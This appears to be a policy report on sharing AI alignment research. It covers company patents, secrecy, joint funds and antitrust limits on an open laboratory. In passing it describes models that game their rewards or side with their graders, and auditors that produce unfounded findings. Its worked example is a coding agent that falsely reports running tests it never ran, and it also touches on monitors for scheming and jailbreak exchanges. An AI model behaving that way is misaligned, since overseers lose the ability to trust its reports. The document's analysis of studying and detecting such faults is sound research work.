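The most detailed evidence on patents comes from *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by the patent data firm PatentVest. It covers the 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself and acquired most of the others by buying two start-ups. PatentVest found that none of the 69 families covers how OpenAI designs, trains or aligns its models.

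A few of the filings do concern safety. One covers a model that flags sexual, hateful or violent text, and another covers a way to remove personal information. A third describes software that lets an AI system operate a computer. Before the system clicks on anything, a safety check examines the system's description of the planned action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. That comes close to an alignment technique, since it could catch a system doing something its user didn't intend. So PatentVest's finding holds for methods of training a model to behave well, but less clearly for methods of monitoring it.

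PatentVest explains the pattern by saying that OpenAI patents what competitors can see and keeps the rest secret. This makes sense because a patent is of little use if its owner can't tell who is infringing it. Infringement is harder to detect in a training run, which takes place inside a rival's data centre, than in an AI system that anyone can watch operate a computer.

Anthropic has filed even less. PatentVest counts about 17 patent families for Anthropic, but the company originally filed only about one of them, on an AI system that operates software. GreyB, another patent-data firm, credits Anthropic with 12 US applications, but its list of the most-cited ones seems to include older patents that Anthropic bought. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists a pending application, filed in September 2025, on fine-tuning generative models so that their output has "a target property".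 The application's title could equally describe making a chatbot harmless or making an image generator follow a style.

These searches miss the companies' recent filings, because patent offices normally keep applications confidential for about 18 months. PatentVest points out that OpenAI published its work on RLHF, the most important older technique, without patenting it, so neither OpenAI nor anyone else can now patent what it disclosed.

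### OpenAI's pledge

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), a short statement first posted in October 2024, OpenAI also pledges to use its patents "only defensively". The pledge stops protecting anyone who threatens OpenAI with a claim, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

The last exception could be very wide. OpenAI doesn't define harm, and a competitor that takes its customers arguably harms it. The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI's patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that the exceptions are so broad that the statement is less of a promise than it appears. There is also little law on such pledges, so *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a journal article, analyses this one through a British dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, which produced the first court ruling on how to interpret and enforce a patent pledge.

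The SGC bars its scientists from applying for patents, so there are none to misuse later. OpenAI can keep filing for patents, and users of its inventions have to trust it to interpret its pledge generously. So far it has given them no reason to worry, since PatentVest found no patent lawsuits started by OpenAI.

### Secrecy is the larger barrier

AI companies disclose especially little about their training data and computing power, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 the previous year to 40, though some of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies. Companies ran many evaluations of their main models but often explained little about their methods.

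Data can be a large part of an alignment technique. Two companies could follow the same published description of RLHF and get quite different models if they gave their human raters different instructions. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI says its training data include information from users and human trainers, but does not clearly explain how it acquires data.

DeepMind has also made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to Fortune, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The restrictions also affected safety research. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind had blocked some papers revealing weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid looking hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shares a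 lot of research, and Google DeepMind's *Publications* includes a July 2026 entry on testing whether advanced models can act stealthily.

Secrecy hurts DeepMind too, because researchers want to publish. Some former staff said they left because of the restrictions. Zeki's researchers think the policy may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The departures coincided with the change, but the timing alone doesn't show that the policy caused them, and rivals were also offering enormous pay.

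Anthropic publishes much more of its alignment work, and its *Alignment Science Blog* lists studies of training methods, ways to monitor models and cases where monitors fail. In one post, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and find bad behaviour they had planted in them. Their first two reward methods failed because the model learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including models with nothing to find. Trained this way, the small model Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Opus 4.6 on their tests. They released the paper and the code, so a rival can adapt the method to its own models and avoid the two reward methods that failed.

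### Would publishing a paper be enough?

A published method can still be impossible for outsiders to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether training teaches a model to please whatever is grading it. The researchers gave the model invented documents saying that its grader liked one thing and some other authority, such as its users, liked another, then looked at which side it took. They ran this test on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader.

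Outsiders can read how the test works but can't download those four versions of o3. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) therefore applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after a similar kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3's training may have been too different or too short to produce it, or the original result may be less general than it looked. Someone with both sets of models could start to work out which explanation is right, but only OpenAI and its partners have the o3 versions.

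A duty to publish would therefore have to cover more than papers. An SGC probe comes with a control and instructions. To be as useful, an alignment technique would need to come with its code, its training data and ideally a model to try it on. Companies would have good reasons to withhold some of this. A version of a powerful model without safety training could help criminals as well as researchers, and a detailed list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it.

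A promise to release techniques would also be harder to enforce than a no-patent rule. If a company secretly applies for a patent after promising not to, outsiders will normally find out when the patent office publishes the application. But if the company keeps a useful technique to itself, there may be nothing for them to find. Even the company might not be sure what it had promised to release, since its engineers adjust training constantly and few of the adjustments have a name.

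A no-patent rule without a duty to publish could even slightly increase secrecy, because patent applicants have to disclose their inventions. Little information would be lost, though. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) notes that OpenAI's patents describe its models and training only broadly, and that applicants don't have to include any code.

### Why patents could still matter

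Patents on training methods have become easier to get in the United States. In September 2025, an appeals panel at the US patent office reconsidered a DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without making it forget earlier ones (*Ex parte Desjardins*). A lower panel had rejected it partly because US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas. The appeals panel withdrew that objection because the invention improved how the model worked. The patent office then told its examiners to take the decision into account. By February 2026 the office was treating AI inventions more favourably on this point than it had in years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026).

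A company could describe many alignment techniques in similar terms, as improvements in how a model works, but it would still have to show that each technique was new and not obvious. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the appeals panel left in place a separate rejection of DeepMind's claims as obvious.

A patent can also block people who discover the same technique independently, which secrecy can't do. Suppose companies A and B separately find the same way to stop a model from deceiving its users. B can use the method if A keeps its own work secret, but if A patents it, B may have to pay for a license, find another method or do without. This could easily happen in alignment, where several companies are working on the same few problems.

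If companies had to publish their alignment techniques, patents would become more attractive. A company could apply for a patent on Monday and publish on Tuesday, and rivals could then read about the technique but would need permission to use it. A duty to publish would therefore need to come with a ban on patents, even though the ban would do little by itself. The SGC has both rules, and its ban on patents likewise matters most for results it has promised to release.

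Pledges are also hard to rely on because a company's ownership or finances can change. PatentVest reports that OpenAI confidentially filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. A company with new shareholders, or one in financial trouble, might want to make money from patents it had never enforced, or sell them to someone who would enforce them.

The main argument against worrying about alignment patents is that patents on training are hard to enforce. A company would have to prove what a competitor did inside its own data centre. It might get the evidence through a lawsuit, but it would first need grounds to suspect the competitor. For now, a ban on alignment patents is best seen as a precaution with little downside, which companies could accept more easily before anyone owns a patent worth keeping.

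### Is alignment precompetitive?

Rivals will share research if they expect to compete on something else, but it isn't clear that AI companies see alignment this way. Suppose a company has to delay a new model because it fails the company's own alignment tests. A better alignment technique might let the company start selling the model sooner, so these techniques could be worth a lot of money.

Alignment techniques can also cut costs and attract customers. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a way to train models to behave safely without large amounts of human data, which are slow and expensive to collect. An undated Anthropic information sheet presents the company's alignment research as relevant to businesses that use AI. But both companies published this research. A company that wants customers to believe its models are safe has to show them evidence,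 so some of the commercial value of alignment research comes from publishing it.

People from competing companies have also worked together recently. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has seven authors: Teun van der Weij and three colleagues from Apollo, and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. They propose a way to measure how much different training pressures contribute when a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. If developers knew which pressure was making a model more deceptive, they could change the training instead of trying to correct the model afterwards.

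This shows that OpenAI and Anthropic will let their researchers co-author an alignment paper even while the companies compete for customers and staff, but not that they would pool money or exchange secrets. Each company contributed one author, and according to a note on the paper, its research agenda and broader judgements about AI risk are those of the Apollo authors, not necessarily of the others or their employers. The subject probably also made agreement easier. A general theory of training is closer to the SGC's protein structures than to a drug, because each company still has to work out what it means for its own models.

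Finished training recipes are harder to share, and whether a company shares them may depend on what it expects its rivals to do without them. Suppose company A has a technique that makes its new model safe enough to release. If sharing it lets rival B release a similar model at the same time, A earns $400 million less. If B releases an unsafe model instead, there is a 6 per cent chance of a serious accident, which would cost A $10 billion through new restrictions and lost customers. The technique would reduce that chance to 1 per cent.

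| Without A's technique, B would | Sales A loses by publishing | Expected accident costs A avoids | Net effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold its model back | $400 million | None | −$400 million |
| Release it anyway | None | $500 million | +$500 million |

With these invented figures, A gains by publishing if it thinks the chance that B would release the unsafe model anyway is above about 44 per cent. So A has more reason to share with a reckless competitor than with a careful one. But publishing gives the technique to both, and the reckless one might not use it.

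## Could rival AI companies fund alignment research on these terms?

AI companies already fund some alignment research jointly, and OpenAI has put more into one shared fund than an SGC member pays over five years. But none of the companies' joint arrangements appears to combine shared funding with a general duty to release the results. A laboratory run on the SGC's terms could probably work for tests of how models behave. It would be harder for research on training methods, and hardest for research that needs a company's unreleased model.

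### Has anyone proposed it?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the SGC, or drug-industry consortia in general, for AI safety. People who want more cooperation between AI developers usually borrow examples from other fields. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, uses the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. The paper argues that some AI safety advances likewise give a developer very little competitive edge, so developers would gain by sharing them. This is close to the drug industry's idea of precompetitive research.

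*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* compares AI safety with the particle physics laboratory CERN and the Human Genome Project, and finds that AI safety lacks both shared facilities and a single agreed goal. The missing goal is probably the harder problem for a consortium. Alignment researchers have nothing like the list of proteins the SGC could start with, where everyone agreed on what counted as a finished structure.

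*An international collaborative hub for advancing AI safety* comes closest to a consortium plan. It proposes an organisation called Ethics Nexus, with alignment techniques as its top priority. Members would get access to research according to how much they contributed, and the public would get "appropriately sanitized research syntheses". The plan deals with free riders by keeping the results from them, which is the opposite of the SGC's approach.

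### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit founded in 2023. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale, have a track record on safety and intend to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025). A university or charity therefore couldn't join, although it could join the SGC.

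In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety purposes. These include creating training data to fix a known safety gap, so the agreement covers some alignment work.

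By early 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum says this has helped members make their models safer, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much any company has shared. The exchange is confidential, and the Forum designed it to protect members' intellectual property.

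The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders set it up in October 2023 with just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, which the companies control, then took over managing the grants.

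In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists an Apollo Research project on monitors that look for scheming by AI agents without access to the agents' internal workings. Many of the other projects concern biological and cyber risks, so only part of this money goes to alignment.

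### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million (over €6 million), more than the SGC's €5 million membership fee.

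The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The institute funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. The projects range from work on making AI easier to inspect to an economic study of how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

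The UK AI Security Institute publishes the research priorities, but the companies can influence which projects get money. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. At the SGC, members nominate proteins and the managers choose among them.

The ownership terms are also quite different from the SGC's. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients own any intellectual property they create. The Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it, which it may pass on to others. So if a university patented a training method, the project could apparently still let every AI company use it. But a licence wouldn't help a company that didn't know how the method worked, and the funders decide case by case whether recipients may publish.

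For-profit companies may sell shares to venture capitalists, which gives them a reason to keep their best results private. OpenAI set stricter terms in an earlier grant programme of its own, expecting recipients to publish their results or otherwise make them public. So at least one AI company has been willing to pay outsiders for alignment research and let its rivals read it.

### How they compare with the SGC

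| | SGC | Forum's sharing agreement | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | Universities and a charity | No, the members run it | Not since 2025 | A government institute |
| Confidential nominations | Yes | No, members share directly through the Forum | None apparent | None apparent |
| Countable goals | Structures and probes promised for each phase | None apparent | None apparent | Milestones for each project |
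| Outside quality review | Independent academics review finished probes | None apparent | Reviewers assess proposals | Experts assess proposals, and the project team checks final reports |
| Duty to release results | Yes | No | None apparent | No, case by case |
| Patents | Forbidden | Members keep their rights | No ban apparent | Recipients may own them |

The largest gap is that neither the Alignment Project nor the Forum lets a company privately request research on a particular fault in its new model. A company in the Alignment Project can back a proposal it likes, but it has no private channel for such requests. The Forum's members can tell one another about faults, but the Forum doesn't run a laboratory to study them.

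Another difference is that the two funds put most of their effort into choosing good proposals, whereas the SGC checks the finished probe against a published standard. Checking the result matters because an excellent proposal can still produce a test that doesn't work.

### A worked design

Suppose six AI companies each pay €5 million over five years to a university laboratory, with no company employees in charge. The €30 million total would be about the size of the Alignment Project's first round. It might pay for 25 researchers and a modest amount of computing if the companies also gave free access to their released models.

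Company A has noticed that its coding agent sometimes reports running tests it never ran. It would go through these steps:

1. Company A tells the laboratory's project manager privately and supplies some examples. Two other companies nominate much the same fault.
2. The laboratory combines the three nominations into a project on false reports of completed work, and announces it without naming anyone.
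3. Its researchers reproduce the fault in an open model, so that they can later release everything without exposing a company's system.
4. They build a test that compares what an agent says it did with a record of what it did. They also build matching tasks in which the agent really did the work, which play the part of a probe's negative control.
5. Scientists from the companies review the results, followed by independent academics. A separate team then repeats the main experiment using only the files the laboratory plans to release.
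6. The laboratory publishes the test, the data, the code and the open model, and nobody patents them.

The SGC's reviewers don't appear to repeat experiments, but repeating them should be cheaper in alignment research because another team can run the same code without making a molecule first.

Published criteria would matter as much as they do for probes. Suppose an agent makes a false report in 2 per cent of its runs, and the test catches 90 per cent of those. In 10,000 runs, the test would catch 180 of the 200 false reports. The table shows how much the test's usefulness depends on how many honest runs it flags by mistake.

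| Honest runs wrongly flagged | False reports found | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 95% |

Nearly three-quarters of the flags from a test with a 5 per cent error rate would be wrong, so the laboratory could refuse to release any test that wrongly flagged more than 1 per cent of honest runs. It could also refuse to release any that worked on only one company's models. It could promise, say, 15 tests and 5 training methods in five years, all on faults that members had nominated, so that it couldn't meet its quota by choosing easy faults.

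Companies might hesitate to nominate their products' worst faults, because a nomination is a written admission that customers or people suing the company could try to obtain. The Forum similarly warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report an incident to regulators. Confidentiality among members wouldn't solve this, so the laboratory might also need an agreement with regulators about how they would treat nominations.

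### Which research would fit?

| Output | Fit | What the laboratory could release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and other measuring tools | Good | Method, code, most of the test items, and results on open models |
| Training methods | Mixed | Code, training data, and an open model before and after training |
| Work on an unreleased model | Poor | The method and perhaps a summary, but not the model |

Measuring tools fit these terms best because companies can agree on how to measure a fault while still competing to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum's members have already done this for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a public scale that rates each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking public comments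 until 21 December 2026 and plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, which is the kind of check an SGC-style laboratory would make before releasing a tool.

Shared tests could still help some companies more than others. If only one of the six models does badly on the false-report test, the company that makes it has paid for evidence against its own product and might prefer that the laboratory had never built the test. The SGC rarely had this problem because its probes don't rank members' drugs. The laboratory could publish results only for open models and let each company decide whether to publish its own, though customers would soon run the test themselves on any model they could buy.

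Training methods are closer to the product, and the laboratory couldn't be sure a method that worked on a small open model would work on a much larger one. Companies could try the method and tell the laboratory privately whether it worked. The laboratory could then publish a combined result, such as "three of four companies saw an improvement". But if a company found a better version of the method, the SGC's rule wouldn't require it to share that version.

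Unreleased models are the hardest to test, but testing them often matters most because it can catch faults before release. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage such work on unreleased systems. Commercial secrecy seems an equally likely reason. The laboratory could avoid part of the problem by sending its test to the company to run internally, but the laboratory would then have to trust the company's account of the results.

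### Competition law

Antitrust law forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. US courts generally judge joint research under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. An agreement between companies to fix prices is illegal without any such weighing.

The government currently has no guidelines on which collaborations between competitors antitrust law allows. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the previous administration withdrew the old ones in its final weeks and didn't replace them. In July 2026 the two federal antitrust agencies were still working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic has asked for guidance on safety cooperation.

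Companies can normally reduce their risk in two other ways. They can notify the government of a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits the damages they would pay if they lost a lawsuit. They can also ask an agency for its opinion on their plan. Just Security argues that neither helps much with AI safety, because research moves too fast for formal contracts and an opinion often takes months. This objection is fair for two companies that need to share information next week, but it applies much less to a laboratory with a written agreement and five years of funding, which could wait a few months to open.

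Most of the argument in 2026 has been about a different kind of cooperation, in which AI companies would slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to do this. The administration called the request "moat-digging" because it suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

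An SGC-style laboratory wouldn't need a special antitrust exemption, because its members would make no promises about when to release a model or how capable to make it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The US Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, and most opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one expert who doubted that a court could accept greater safety as a justification for less competition, though joint research that doesn't reduce competition wouldn't need that justification.

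The administration also seems comfortable with some meetings between rivals. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the president, agreeing to meet regularly to set safety standards (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and signing it does not give the companies immunity from antitrust law.

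The position in Europe is broadly similar. The European Union exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25 per cent or less. The leading AI companies might well exceed that, and would then have to show that their particular agreement was lawful. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports a senior US official's view that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

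Some risk would remain. One of the Chamber's experts said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. The laboratory's members could do the same by persuading customers to reject any model that hadn't passed an expensive test. Giving the tests away would make this harder. Meeting companies one at a time, as the SGC does, would also give rivals fewer chances to discuss prices or release dates.

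Approval from regulators also wouldn't stop private lawsuits. One filed on 18 September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of agreeing to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary that ChatGPT wrote. A research laboratory is a less obvious target than such an agreement, but its members would still want lawyers involved.

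### Methods that also make models more capable

Like RLHF, a method that stops an agent from lying about its work could also make the agent a better product. An open laboratory would give such methods to every developer, including careless ones, and might speed up the whole field.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, using an economic model in which companies race to build advanced AI and share the risk of a disaster. If safety research becomes more productive, the risk falls, but the companies respond by racing faster. In the model, this cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain, which still leaves better safety research worth having. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including that safety research is separate from research that makes AI more capable. A method that improved both safety and capability could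 cancel more of the gain.

The laboratory could begin with tests, which mostly help developers locate problems rather than fix them. For training methods, it could ask independent reviewers before each project whether the likely safety benefit justified the extra capability. The reviewers would sometimes be wrong, and an approved project might turn out to be mainly a way to build better agents. The SGC's rule would still require the laboratory to release the results. An AI version would need an exception, and the members would have to agree on it before they knew whose commercial interests it would serve.

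The Forum instead lets recipients use shared information only for safety. This restriction works among six companies that have signed a contract, but it can't work for results on a public website, because nobody could check how every reader used them.

### Results that publication would spoil

Publishing some safety results makes them less useful or even harmful. A detailed account of a weakness can help attackers before developers have fixed it. A public test can become unreliable if developers train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The Forum plans to share some tools only through restricted channels because it considers them too sensitive to publish.

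A laboratory could handle the two problems separately. When it finds a weakness, it could tell the affected developers, give them a fixed time to respond, and then publish the general finding without the details an attacker would need. It could immediately publish its scale for rating weaknesses, as the Forum did with jailbreaks.

The laboratory could keep some of its test tasks secret. Suppose it writes 1,000 tasks, publishes 700 and withholds 300. If a model passes 95 per cent of the public tasks but only 70 per cent of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public set. Each year the laboratory could publish the old secret tasks and write new ones, so every task would eventually become public. The SGC gives roughly the same justification for withholding screening results during a prediction contest.

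Companies might use these exceptions to bury embarrassing results. An outside committee should therefore decide what to withhold, with a date for reviewing each decision. The laboratory should also publish the number of results it is holding back. If half of its work were still secret after a year, outsiders would know that the duty to release was having little effect.

### Research that dates in months

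AI companies release new models every few months, while the SGC plans in phases of about five years. Existing funds struggle to keep up with the companies. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the recipients in December 2025. The Alignment Project planned to choose its projects within four months of opening, but recommends that they last between 6 and 24 months. The models that a two-year project set out to study may be replaced several times before it ends.

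The SGC's long phases fix the funding and the overall goals, but managers choose individual projects along the way, so the length of a phase is less of an obstacle than it seems. An alignment laboratory could take nominations every three months and aim to release a first version of each test three months later. Its permanent staff could start at once, whereas a university with a new grant often has to hire someone first. The laboratory would also have to retire tests that every leading model passed, and count new versions of a test separately from new tests so that it couldn't inflate its results.

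Steady funding would be at least as important as speed. The Alignment Project's organisers first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job at an AI company would probably want a firmer promise of funding.

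Even a fast laboratory would be too slow to help with some faults. A company that needs to fix its agent before a release next month will do the work itself. Shared research is better suited to faults that have persisted through several generations of models at more than one company, since those will probably still exist when the results come out.
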